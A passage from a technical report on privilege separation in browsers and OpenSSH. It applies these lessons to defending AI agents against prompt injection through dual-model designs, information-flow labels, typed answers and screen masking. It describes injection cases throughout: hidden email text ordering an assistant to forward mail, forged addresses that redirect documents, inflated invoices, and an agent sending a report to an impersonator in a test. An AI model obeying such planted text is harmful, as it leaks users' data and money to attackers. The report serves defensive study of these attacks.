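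All this took five years and required changing or adding about 450,000 lines of code. The number of renderers for a typical user rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller, and total memory use rose by only 9–13%. Chrome turned the feature on for all sites on desktop, but on Android only for sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Mozilla started similar work on Firefox in 2018 and began releasing it in 2021, as The Hacker News (2021) reported.

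### Dividing by code or by data

*SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 211 research efforts and 61 working systems, distinguishes two ways of dividing a program. Dividing by code suits programs in which some code is less trustworthy than the rest. For example, a designer can isolate an image library that might have bugs. Dividing by data, so that the same code runs in a separate process for each client or website, suits programs that serve parties who distrust each other.

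Chromium's 2008 design divided the browser by code, and Site Isolation also divided it by data. The email assistant from the start of this report presents the same choice. If one quarantined model reads the whole inbox, a hostile message can't send mail, but it may change what the model reports about any of the others. Running the model separately on each message would prevent this, but it would require more model calls, and something would still have to combine the answers.

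Splitting a program into more parts has drawbacks, because every new boundary needs checks on what crosses it. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat these checks as a central problem of the field. Site Isolation also gave the browser process more work. One renderer used to handle a search for a word on a page, but now the browser process has to collect results from several renderers without revealing one site's contents to another. The right number of parts depends on which harms the designer wants to prevent. In 2008, splitting the browser into two parts was nearly enough to protect the user's files but did little to protect the user's bank account.

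### What the privileged part must still parse

Wherever the boundary is, the privileged side has to read something from the other side. Parsing, which turns a stream of bytes into structured data, is a common source of bugs, so all these designers tried to keep it out of privileged code. Bernstein's rule for qmail was "Don't parse". qmail's internal files consist of short records that each begin with a one-letter command, and a program without special privileges does the complicated parsing of address lists.

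For the same reason, Chromium's browser process doesn't decode the icon it shows beside a website's name. It downloads the image, sends it to a renderer for decoding, and copies the plain pixels it gets back to the screen. The 2008 design made an exception for network responses. The browser process parsed their headers itself because moving that work would have complicated the network code and slowed it down.

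In 2019 Chromium's developers turned this practice into a guideline, the Rule of 2. Code may have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, its language allows memory errors, or it runs with high privilege. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* says that the security team will generally not approve code that has all three. qmail-local breaks the rule because it is a C program that reads strangers' mail with a user's full privileges. Willison (2025) links to the rule in *Chromium Docs* as a relative of the lethal trifecta.

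A developer can comply by moving the code into a sandbox, by using a safer language such as Rust, or by proving cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. The rule accepts both approaches from the argument over qmail, since a sandbox limits the damage from a bug and a safer language prevents many bugs. A developer can also convert the input to a much simpler format in a sandbox first, as with the icon. Even if an attacker controls the sandboxed converter, the privileged code reads only a block of pixels and its dimensions.

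The Rule of 2 mainly addresses memory errors. It would not have prevented most of the 8 badly checked calls in the 2008 count, because a program in a safe language can still pass a harmful request to the operating system. Chromium's guideline describes this limit using the example of a file path, which privileged code can read safely even though the path may point somewhere the sender has no right to go. The browser still has to check what the value means before acting on it.

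Some of Chromium's own code breaks the rule. The process that handles network traffic on Windows is written in C++ and, according to the guideline, does not run in a sandbox by default. The developers fixed some of the other violations by replacing the C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one written in Rust, without moving any boundary.

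## Where did the interfaces between separated components fail?

Even in a well-divided program, the trusted side must check every message from the untrusted side, and many publicly documented flaws came from checks that were missing or wrong. An attacker could exploit the OpenSSH flaws below only after taking over the child process by other means. The monitor process usually relied on something about the child that was true only while the child worked as intended.

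### One login with two names

Many Unix systems let administrators choose login methods through PAM (pluggable authentication modules). In OpenSSH, the monitor process handles PAM, and the child process sends it a request for each step. In August 2015, Moritz Jodeit of Blue Frost Security reported that this exchange let an attacker log in as another user.

Blue Frost Security's *BFS-SA-2015-002* (2015) explains the fault in OpenSSH. Early in a login, the child sent the user name, and the monitor process stored it with the matching account record. When the PAM exchange began, the child sent the name again, and the monitor process replaced the stored name but not the account record. PAM then checked the password for the replacement name, while OpenSSH opened the session from the original account record.

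This caused no trouble in normal use, because the child process sent the same name both times. But an attacker who had hijacked the child and had a password for any account on the machine could make it send two different names and log in as any user, including root.

The monitor process had a rule that the child could look up a user name only once, but the rule applied to one type of request and the second name arrived in another. The fix was to stop sending the second name. Miller (2015), in *branch master updated (88763a6 -> 5e75f51)*, described the change as "Don't resend username to PAM; it already has it." This fix and the one for a second PAM flaw together added three lines and removed four. OpenSSH released both the day after Jodeit's report.

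Jodeit (2015), in the mailing-list reply *Re*, traced the flaw to PAM code that OpenSSH had adopted from FreeBSD in 2003, the year after it introduced privilege separation. (Blue Frost's advisory dates privilege separation to version 5.9, but that version added the sandbox.) Passing the same name to a function twice is harmless in an undivided program, which may be why nobody questioned it for twelve years.

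### Requests in an unexpected order

Jodeit's second flaw, CVE-2015-6564, involved the request that ends a PAM exchange. When the monitor process received this request, it freed the memory that held the details of the exchange. It accepted the request only once, because freeing the same memory twice is dangerous. But the code assumed that no other PAM requests would follow, so the monitor continued to accept them, and they used the freed memory.

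Blue Frost Security found no useful way to exploit this flaw. The danger was that a hijacked child might take PAM's place and approve its own login, but only the request that ended the exchange could decide a login, and the child would already have used that request. A rule meant to prevent one memory error probably prevented a much worse outcome. However, NVD's *CVE-2015-6564*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as complete.

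Miller's immediate repair cleared the monitor process's pointer to the memory after freeing it, so a late request could no longer reach the old contents. This fixed the memory error, but the monitor process still accepted requests out of order.

In the discussion that followed, Solar Designer asked whether the flaws affected servers on which administrators had turned off the relevant login methods. Jodeit replied that the monitor process accepted every PAM request as long as PAM itself was on. A hijacked child could therefore send requests that an uncompromised child on that server would never need.

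Miller dealt with this a year later, after a reminder from Solar Designer. *Tighten monitor state-machine flow for PAM calls* (Miller, 2016) made the monitor process enforce a stricter order of requests. Next, *upstream commit* (Miller, signing as djm, 2016) allowed login requests only for methods the administrator had enabled. Miller's *tighten PAM monitor calls* (2016) did the same for PAM's question-and-answer logins. The three changes added 43 lines and removed 8. In another reply titled *Re*, Miller (2016) wrote that they enforced the expected flow of requests "more rigorously and explicitly".

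A fourth change covered GSSAPI, an interface to outside login systems such as Kerberos. Miller (2016), in *GSSAPI monitor hardening*, asked users to test it and noted that any mistake would be obvious at once, because the server would drop connections during login. A practical advantage of strict rules is that ordinary users notice within minutes when one is too strict, whereas a rule that is too loose breaks nothing and can go uncorrected for years.

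### Memory that both sides can write to

CVE-2016-10012 was in the memory manager that let the monitor and child processes share zlib's compression data. The manager also kept its records of free and used space in shared memory, so a hijacked child could alter them, and the monitor had to check them before relying on them.

One check tested whether an address plus a size had wrapped round to a smaller number. The C language allows compilers to assume that this never happens, so a compiler may delete the test. OpenSSH's *release 7.4* confirms that some optimising compilers could remove the manager's bounds checks, so some users were running a program without a check the developers had written.

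According to the release notes, a second mistake let the child reach the memory manager even when compression before login was turned off, the default for more than ten years. Most servers were therefore exposed to a flaw in a feature they didn't use.

Stack, an MIT tool for finding checks that compilers may delete, revealed the flaw. The developers repaired it by deleting the manager and the feature it served, which removed 598 lines and added 18. In a later *upstream commit*, djm (2016) explains that compressing data so early was a bad idea for cryptographic reasons, and that the manager had made the attack surface considerably larger.

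The same release fixed a possible leak in the other direction. The server sometimes needed a larger block of memory while reading a private key, and the standard function for enlarging a block may copy the data elsewhere and leave the old copy behind. A child process starts with a copy of its parent's memory, so it might have received parts of the key that the monitor process was supposed to keep from it. The developers called the leak theoretical and had not seen it happen with keys of normal size.

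### The wrong handle

Chromium's sandboxed renderers and its browser process communicate through a message system called Mojo. A Mojo message can carry handles as well as data. A handle gives the receiving process access to something another process has opened, much like the file descriptors that OpenSSH's monitor passes to the child.

In 2025 Google fixed two flaws in this system, CVE-2025-2783 in March and CVE-2025-4609 in May. Attackers were already using the March flaw when Google fixed it. According to the public vulnerability entries, in both cases Mojo could provide an incorrect handle on Windows, which could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

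A handle is a kind of capability, so any process that holds it can use it without further permission. No later check will catch a handle that went to the wrong process. The code that delivers messages is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even if it makes no decisions about the requests they contain.

### Believing the reply

In the OpenSSH flaws of 2015, the untrusted side sent requests that the trusted side shouldn't have accepted. A trusted component can also fail by requesting something from an untrusted one and relying on a false answer. Checkoway and Shacham described this danger in *Iago Attacks* (2013).

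An application sometimes can't trust the operating system beneath it, for instance because the computer belongs to someone else. Special protection can stop the system from reading the application's memory. But the application still relies on the kernel for files, memory and network data, and its programmers assumed that the kernel would return correct results. A hostile kernel can choose results that influence what the application does or make it leak data.

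Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, point out that developers have spent decades hardening the system-call interface, but only to protect the kernel from applications. The interface is weak at protecting applications from the kernel. Some systems add a layer of code between the two to check the kernel's responses. InkTag and MiniBox, for example, checked or managed requests for memory. Several studies have shown that such layers still miss some flaws.

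A planner that queries a quarantined model is in the same position as the application, because it uses the model's reply even though it never reads the hostile email.

### Eight kinds of interface flaw

Lefeuvre and colleagues treat all these problems as one family. They define an interface flaw as a confused deputy problem in which a component is its own deputy. The component fails to check how others use its interface, or how it uses theirs. They divide the family into three classes and eight kinds.

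| Class | Kind of flaw | What the victim wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Exposed memory addresses | Shared data doesn't show where things are in memory |
| Leaked data | Exposed private data | Shared data contains nothing secret |
| Corrupted data | Bad pointer | An address from the other side is safe to use |
| Corrupted data | Bad size or index | A length or position is within bounds |
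| Corrupted data | Other bad object | A text, number or file record is valid |
| Timing | Wrong order of calls | Calls arrive in the intended order |
| Timing | Bad lock | A shared lock is in a valid state |
| Timing | Change after checking | Shared data stays the same after a check |

A lock is a marker that keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.

Most of the OpenSSH flaws fit this scheme easily. CVE-2015-6564 involves calls made in the wrong order, and the possible key leak is exposed private data. The flaw with two user names is harder to place. Both names were valid, and the password was correct for one of them, but the names were supposed to match. The closest category is "other bad object", which is hard to prevent automatically because an object's validity depends on its meaning in the program.

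The study compared nine existing defences. None covered all eight kinds of interface failure, and none addressed bad locks. The broadest was RLBox, which Firefox uses to isolate some of its libraries. RLBox copies some data automatically, and a program that uses it won't compile until its developers have written checks for the rest. RLBox can't verify that those checks are correct.

### How the fuzzer tested the boundaries

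To find out how common these flaws are, Lefeuvre and colleagues built ConfFuzz, a fuzzer. Fuzzers feed altered data to a program and look for crashes. ConfFuzz alters the data that one part of a program passes to another, while most fuzzers alter outside input, such as files or network traffic.

Most of the programs in the study were undivided. The researchers chose a place where a developer might want to divide each program and treated one side as hostile. ConfFuzz read the functions and data types at that boundary from the program's debugging information, then ran the program on a normal task. When a call crossed the boundary, ConfFuzz could change its arguments, its result or any data the two sides shared.

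A separate tool detected memory errors on the victim's side. ConfFuzz altered data very often at first. Once new crashes became rare, it altered early calls less often so that the program would run further before failing. It discarded crashes in which the hostile side had only damaged itself, merged duplicates, and repeated each crash to find the smallest set of changes that caused it.

The study covered 25 applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations. Earlier research had proposed 16 of these as places to divide a program. In 31 combinations, the hostile side was a library or add-on module, as in a sandbox. In the other eight, the application was hostile and the component had something to protect, such as encryption keys.

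ConfFuzz recorded 15,371 crashes, which it reduced to 629 distinct flaws. It found 379 flaws in the 31 sandbox cases, about 12 per boundary, and 250 in the other eight cases, about 31 per boundary. The encryption program GPG accounted for 105 of those 250. Only three of the 39 cases showed no flaws.

ImageMagick, a program that converts images, shows how a flaw in an interface can completely undo a separation. It uses a Ghostscript library notorious for serious bugs, and an earlier research tool, Cali, could automatically move this library into a separate process. But ImageMagick gave the library a function for sending messages back, and this function did not adequately check the address the library supplied before copying each message there. A hijacked library could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory. Nobody had needed to check the address while both parts ran in one process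 and trusted each other.

The results for OpenSSL were equally bad. At least eight studies had proposed isolating this cryptography library, or only its keys, so that an attacker who took over the rest of a server couldn't steal the keys. In the version that isolated only the keys, the caller told the encryption function where to find both the data and the key. The function didn't check whether the "data" was itself a protected key, so a caller could misuse it to recover one. The isolated part used its legitimate access to the keys on behalf of a caller that had none, as Hardy's compiler did with the billing file. Fixing this would take more than a few added checks, because the isolated part would have to keep its own record of where valid keys are and refuse any data location that overlaps them.

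### What predicted many flaws or few

The size of an interface was almost unrelated to its number of flaws. The correlation was below 0.1, whether the researchers counted all the functions in the interface or only those they tested. Apache's module interface had one function in the study and 71 flaws. In ImageMagick, the PNG library had 44 flaws and the TIFF library had 14, although both did the same job and the tests covered a similar number of functions in each.

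The amount of a program's internal state that crossed the boundary mattered more. Apache gives each module a record that describes the current request and has more than 75 fields. Over 60% of those fields are pointers, many to other complicated records. The module in the study used a separate library to process Markdown, a simple text format. When the researchers put the boundary around that library instead, the interface had four functions and only 13 flaws.

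The same was true of other modules. The five module boundaries had 166 of the 379 flaws in the sandbox cases, an average of 33 each, compared with about 8 each at the other 26 boundaries. Modular programs can be harder to divide than developers often assume. These modules were built for speed and flexibility, which required access to the main program's internals.

In all three combinations without flaws, the trusted program only sent data to the library and used nothing that came back. Two used the part of an XML library that writes files, and one used a library for audit logs. The researchers tested all 47 functions of the XML writer without finding a flaw, then confirmed by hand that none was possible. This one-way interface is the safest in the study, but it works only when the trusted side doesn't need an answer. An email assistant can use it to send logs but not to look up the time of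 a meeting.

Bad data also travelled further than expected. In about a third of the sandbox cases, the hostile component could crash more than one other component. For instance, the download tool curl received a bad address and length from its HTTP library and passed them to its encryption library, which crashed even though the two libraries never communicated directly. A component that receives messages only from trusted components may therefore still need to check them. The same would apply to an AI monitor that reads a trusted planner's account of an untrusted email.

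About 42% of the crashes needed more than one change to the data. In many of the sandbox cases, the hostile component reported an error, and the victim then used other bad data while handling that error. Programs often look at the error code first, so the researchers recommend checking all data that has crossed the boundary before acting on any of it.

### How to read the number 629

The study's introduction calls these 629 flaws "potential vulnerabilities", which is fair because many of the divisions were hypothetical and an attacker would first need to take over the hostile side. Developers would need fewer than 629 repairs, because a handful of shared objects often caused most of the flaws at an interface.

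In other ways, the number is too low. Test runs reached anywhere from 4% of the functions at one boundary to 100% at others. ConfFuzz did not test for leaked addresses, leaked data or data that changed after being checked, and it only partly tested for calls made in the wrong order and faulty locking, so its results don't show how many flaws of these kinds the programs had.

ConfFuzz also depends on crashes to detect flaws, which is a serious limit because the OpenSSH flaw with two user names didn't cause one. The monitor process carried on normally and logged in the wrong person. A similar count for an AI system would miss cases where a monitor approved the wrong payment without raising an error.

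Finally, the study mostly measured what happens when someone adds a boundary to a program whose parts used to trust each other. It can't show how many flaws to expect in an interface designed from the start for hostile messages. The web server Nginx offers one hint, because its developers had divided it years earlier into a privileged master process and less privileged workers. ConfFuzz found a flaw between them that was about ten years old, though the possible damage was small. When a worker crashed, the master released the worker's locks in shared memory and relied on their contents, which a hijacked worker could have changed.

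ConfFuzz also found a flaw in the password-checking code of sudo, a program that lets users run commands as root. The code mishandled short passwords. ConfFuzz exposed the flaw by treating the rest of sudo as hostile, but an ordinary user could also trigger it by typing a short password. Testing internal boundaries can therefore find bugs that matter even if nobody splits the program into separate components.

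### Interfaces in deployed programs

The 2024 survey by Lefeuvre and colleagues describes separation in practice as "effective but vulnerable". Separation limited the damage from serious flaws in OpenSSH and in a network configuration program from OpenBSD, among others. But researchers also reported interface flaws in OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome. The survey predicts that if separation becomes common, interface flaws "will be the main vulnerabilities of tomorrow".

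The survey also finds that most recent research prototypes let the separated parts share memory, while deployed systems mostly pass messages. The prototypes share memory because it is fast and requires few changes to existing programs. Passing messages is slower because the data must be packed and copied, but it gives the receiver its own copy and an obvious place to check it.

Developers drew the boundaries by hand in nearly all the deployed systems surveyed, usually creating only two or three parts. Automated tools can divide a program more finely with less work, but they don't account for what the data means. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that the more a tool automates, the less it can do to prevent confused deputies. Finer divisions can also make the problem worse, because they put boundaries between internal functions that weren't designed to withstand attacks.

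Many of the tools in the survey don't secure the interface, because their designers assume that the developer has chosen a safe boundary or has already hardened the components. The survey calls this a misconception, because some checks require information that only the separating tool has, such as which memory belongs to which component.

### Defences that the record supports

OpenSSH's short list of request types is a good starting point, and the 2016 changes shortened it by refusing requests for disabled login methods. But the data each request carries also matters. Apache's single function did badly because it passed a huge record full of pointers. Ten requests that each carry a number seem better than one request that carries the program's internal state.

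As CVE-2015-6564 shows, a fixed order of requests also helps, provided the trusted side enforces it, which requires remembering which stage it has reached. Lefeuvre and colleagues add that a hostile component may send several requests at once, or send a new one before the trusted side has finished the last. The trusted side must either cope with this or finish each request before starting the next.

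The trusted side should copy shared data into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise, the other side can change the data between the check and its use. An AI agent's files pose the same problem. If the agent can still edit a script after a monitor approves it, the script that runs may not be the one the monitor approved.

Each important fact should have one authoritative record, held by the trusted side. OpenSSH's monitor process had two records of who was logging in, and used one to check the password and the other to set up the session. Chromium's browser process avoids a similar problem by keeping its own record of which site each renderer belongs to. This suggests that an AI monitor should judge the exact tool call that the program will execute. If it judges the agent's description of the call instead, it could approve an email to a colleague while the program sends it to a stranger.

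When data is too complicated to check, Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend keeping it on the trusted side and letting the other side use it only through a few operations that the trusted side can verify. If that is impossible, they suggest the boundary is probably in the wrong place. Free text passed between two models is a difficult case by this standard, because a program can check its length and format but not whether it will mislead the model that reads it.

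## How can an AI planner be kept away from untrusted content?

When a program can't check whether text will mislead a model, a designer can keep the text away from that model. In 2023, Willison proposed a way to do this called the dual-LLM pattern, which has a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller. The controller is ordinary software that interacts with the user, passes work to the two models and carries out the tool calls that the privileged model requests.

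### Names in place of text

Suppose the user of the email assistant asks for a summary of the latest message. The privileged model requests the message. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the message's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as $VAR2 and reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2 to the user, without receiving the summary's text itself.

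If the latest message is from the vendor, the white text about confidential mail reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. Its instruction may appear in the summary, but the summary goes to the user's screen.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to sort a message into one of several fixed categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of those categories and then show the answer to the privileged model.

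A bug in the controller could undo the separation by pasting the contents of $VAR2 into the privileged model's prompt, and Willison feared that developers would make such mistakes as they added features. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the user into copying private data into the attacker's website. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" but had no better one.

### A safe plan with a false value

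The privileged model chooses its steps without reading hostile text, but those steps may use values taken from such text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts those values, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person, so it is still a confused deputy even though its plan is exactly what the user wanted.

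Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a similar request that can be much safer, in which a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. A hostile calendar entry may corrupt the body of the email, but it can't change the recipient, because the recipient comes from the user's request. Fixing the plan in advance therefore protects the values that the user supplies, but not those that the agent has to look up.

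DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), addresses those exposed values. The privileged model uses only the user's request to write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each value came from. It checks this record against a policy before each tool call.

If a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it came from an email. The sending tool requires a trusted recipient, so it sends the reminder only if the user's policy already covers that address. Otherwise, the assistant asks the user.

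When the task is to answer meeting requests, the vendor's hidden line might supply a new reply address, but the same policy check would catch it.

CaMeL's labels are called capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tokens, they don't authorise anything by themselves. They record where a value came from and who may read it, and a separate policy determines what the agent may do with the value.

Willison welcomed CaMeL because it doesn't depend on a model to recognise attacks. The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model might do it on the user's own computer, and the company that hosts the larger model would never see the mail.

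The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users have to answer questions about cases the policies don't cover. Those questions could cause the same fatigue that made human approval a formality in Claude Code. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells its user, so a summary can still pass a planted instruction to the user, who might follow it.

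### Labels that follow the data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start, while FIDES's planner chooses each tool call after the previous one has returned.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether the data came from a source that an attacker could influence. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read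 a text made from both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data.
- The agent may send data to a set of people R only if all of them belong to the set S of permitted readers, or R ⊆ S.

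The vendor's order to forward confidential mail breaks both rules. The second rule helps even without the first, because an attacker who influences the agent still can't make it send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Under the first rule, once an ordinary agent had read one stranger's email, its whole conversation would count as untrusted, and the policy would block every consequential action after that. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, but only when the data would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. For instance, the planner could see a sender's address that the mail server had authenticated, but only variable names for the subject and body. The policy can also apply different rules to different parts of a tool call, such as requiring a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

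Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden text. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the task is to read three emails and create a calendar event if any contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner requests the meeting details, which go into a variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

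The yes-or-no answer is itself untrusted, so strictly this breaks the first rule. Costa and colleagues deal with this by adding the data's type to its label. They rank types by how much information each can carry, from yes-or-no answers up to choices from a list and then free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted "yes" but refuse an untrusted sentence. The attacker can still determine the answer, and might get a bogus meeting into the calendar.

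Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. Hiding text alone was not enough because the planner could still open an untrusted variable and carry on. These results are good evidence for the labels, but they don't cover the restricted answers, which Costa and colleagues left out of the version they tested.

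### Answers that can't hold an instruction

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) centre their design on restricted answers and trace it back to the work of Provos and colleagues. The quarantined model may send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a predefined list, either singly or combined in a record or short list. Free text has to stay in a variable that the privileged model can't read. The privileged model may send anything to the quarantined model, since the quarantined model can't act.

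One of their agents schedules meetings by email, much like the assistant in this report. The quarantined model reads the correspondence and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed slots. It also writes a description of the meeting and stores it in a variable that the privileged model cannot read. The privileged model compares the times with the user's calendar, then either proposes others or books the meeting. In the attack that Jacob and colleagues tried, the correspondent asked for the user's calendar data for the week. An undivided agent leaked private details in 63% of the exchanges, while the divided agent leaked them in none.

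Choosing the right format takes more work when the task is complicated. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to arrive at one for an agent that repairs software. The quarantined model turns each bug report into a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. A planner that has never read the report uses these to write three possible repair plans. The quarantined side then picks the best plan and returns only its number. An attacker who controls the report can influence the choice of plan but can't write one.

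Allowing short pieces of text would be easier but still risky. The design patterns paper that Willison reviewed suggests giving a coding agent descriptions of outside software with function names limited to 30 characters. Willison doubted that this was safe, because an attacker could write a function name that reads like an order to delete files.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the quarantined model's answers doesn't stop an attacker from feeding the privileged model false information. They consider this a separate problem from prompt injection, but it can still leave a user with the wrong product. Their shopping agent has some protection, because the quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10 and the privileged model uses the median of each. One dishonest reviewer can't move a median very far, though a large group could.

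### Separating the rules from the plan

In CaMeL and FIDES, the policy comes from outside the agent. A policy that has to cover every task will be too broad for most of them, so *Trident* (2026) adds a model that writes narrower rules for each request.

| Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner model | The request, tool descriptions, restricted answers and names of hidden values | Propose tool calls and ask questions about hidden text |
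| Data model | Untrusted text and the question about it | Fill in an answer in a fixed format |
| Policy model | The request, tool descriptions and the administrator's rules | Write the rules for this task |
| Reference monitor (ordinary software) | All of the above | Run a call, refuse it or ask the user |

*Trident* uses a harder example than answering meeting requests. A user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a company event. The user asks the agent to handle the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one giving new bank details for the payment and the other requesting a list of attendees with their dietary and access needs.

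Before any model reads the email, the policy model writes rules that allow the agent to reply to Jane, make one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file and send one message to that vendor's listed contact. The planner then uses the data model to check whether the email contains an invoice and identify which of the three vendors on file sent it. The planner receives these two answers, but it can refer to the amount and a draft reply only by name, without access to their contents. It then looks up the vendor's record, which supplies the account number for the payment.

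These rules block both of the attacker's lines. The new bank details came from the email, and the payment rule accepts only an account from a vendor record. The address for the attendee list belongs neither to Jane nor to the vendor's listed contact. However, the invoice amount also comes from the email, and no trusted record could confirm it, so the attacker could still inflate the bill up to the $5,000 limit.

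The policy model never sees the planner's requests. Those requests would show which permissions the task needs, but they depend partly on answers about untrusted text, so an attacker might use them to influence the rules. Progent, an earlier system, took this risk by updating its policy as tool results arrived. When testers approved every update, between 7% and 42% of attacks on Progent succeeded in *Trident*'s benchmark, depending on the model.

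If the planner proposes a call that the task's rules don't cover but the administrator's rules allow, the monitor usually shows the exact call to the user, who can permit it once. The monitor refuses any call outside the administrator's rules without asking the user. It also counts each answer the planner sees against a budget measured in bits, which limits how far untrusted text can influence the plan.

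*Trident*'s trusted computing base consists of the monitor, the approval screen and the administrator's rules, and includes none of the three models. This design is much closer to what Anderson's panel wanted than one that trusts its planner. The researchers wrote these rules by hand, and a gap in them could let an attack through. In one test they replaced the rules with generic ones, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks.

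### Planners that have to look at a screen

The designs so far assume that the agent uses tools with written descriptions, so it can plan without seeing any data. A computer-use agent instead works from screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. It has to see a page to know where the buttons are, and that page may also contain a stranger's message.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that covers the untrusted parts of a page before the planner sees it. On a webmail page, the planner would see the menus and buttons, with a labelled box in place of the vendor's message. It can query a quarantined model about the box's contents, but must specify the type of answer, such as a date or a yes-or-no value. The planner chooses each step after seeing the page produced by the last one, so it doesn't need a complete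 plan in advance.

Nikolić and colleagues also discuss a proposal for each website to offer a typed interface, so that an agent can write its whole program before it sees a page. Someone would have to build and maintain that interface for every site. Masking requires less from site owners, who only need to mark the parts of their pages that strangers can influence. On the three sites the researchers labelled by hand, 15 to 30 short rules per site were enough.

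With masking, one missed label exposes the planner to an attacker's text. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, therefore start with a covered screen and uncover only what their rules identify as trusted. A missing rule then makes the agent less useful but doesn't expose it to an attack. They compared the two approaches using rules written by language models. Masking left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text on web pages visible, while their own method left none but also hid 56% to 77% of the trusted items. Nikolić and colleagues had found that automatic labels agreed well with human ones. Part of the difference may be that Seip and colleagues define untrusted content more broadly.

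Neither method of covering the screen solves the problem of Bob's address, because a forged address has the same type as a real one and can therefore appear in a restricted answer. When Seip and colleagues tested ordinary computer-use agents on ten hard cases, Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled a colleague's. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks.

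Seip and colleagues propose checking the value against an independent source. Before the agent uses a colleague's address from an email, ordinary software compares it with the user's contact book. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get an address of their own approved. The expected value must come from a component that has never seen the address being checked. Having a model judge whether the value seems right wouldn't be enough, because the value could contain text that persuades the model to approve it.

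This spares the user many approval requests, but it works only when an independent source exists. If the user asks the agent to buy a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that it does.

A misleading advertisement may also confuse an agent into clicking on a form's Title field after the agent has correctly decided to type in the Description field. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) protects both the decision and the click. Before each action, the planner looks at the masked screen and writes a small program that specifies which questions to ask about hidden content and how the answers may affect the action. Software runs the program to get a single action, and the planner never sees the answers. A model then uses the same masked screen to find where to click.

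For the email assistant, such a program might choose the Reply button if the open message requests a meeting and the Next button if it doesn't. The agent then looks at the new screen and writes another program. This is a compromise between CaMeL and an ordinary agent, because the planner fixes each step before that step uses any untrusted content but doesn't fix the whole sequence in advance.

### Meta's Rule of Two

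A developer can also limit the harm from prompt injection without building any of this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its name from Chromium's rule and also draws on Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

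An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" in three ways. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders. It could run without any sensitive data, for example in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft. These precautions are sensible, but none would let an assistant with access to the user's real mailbox answer a new vendor by itself, which is a large part of its job.

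In November 2025, Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram wrongly marked as safe an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things. Such an agent may do harm even without access to private data. Meta, however, intends its rule to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that a user might approve a harmful action without reading it.

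The rule is also too coarse to assess a divided agent. In the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model never reads untrusted text, and the quarantined model can't act. Each model satisfies the rule by itself, yet the assistant can still send Bob's document to an attacker because a false address passes from one model to the other. If the developer applies the rule to the whole assistant, the assistant fails no matter how good the checks between the two models are.

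### Which tasks suit a fixed plan?

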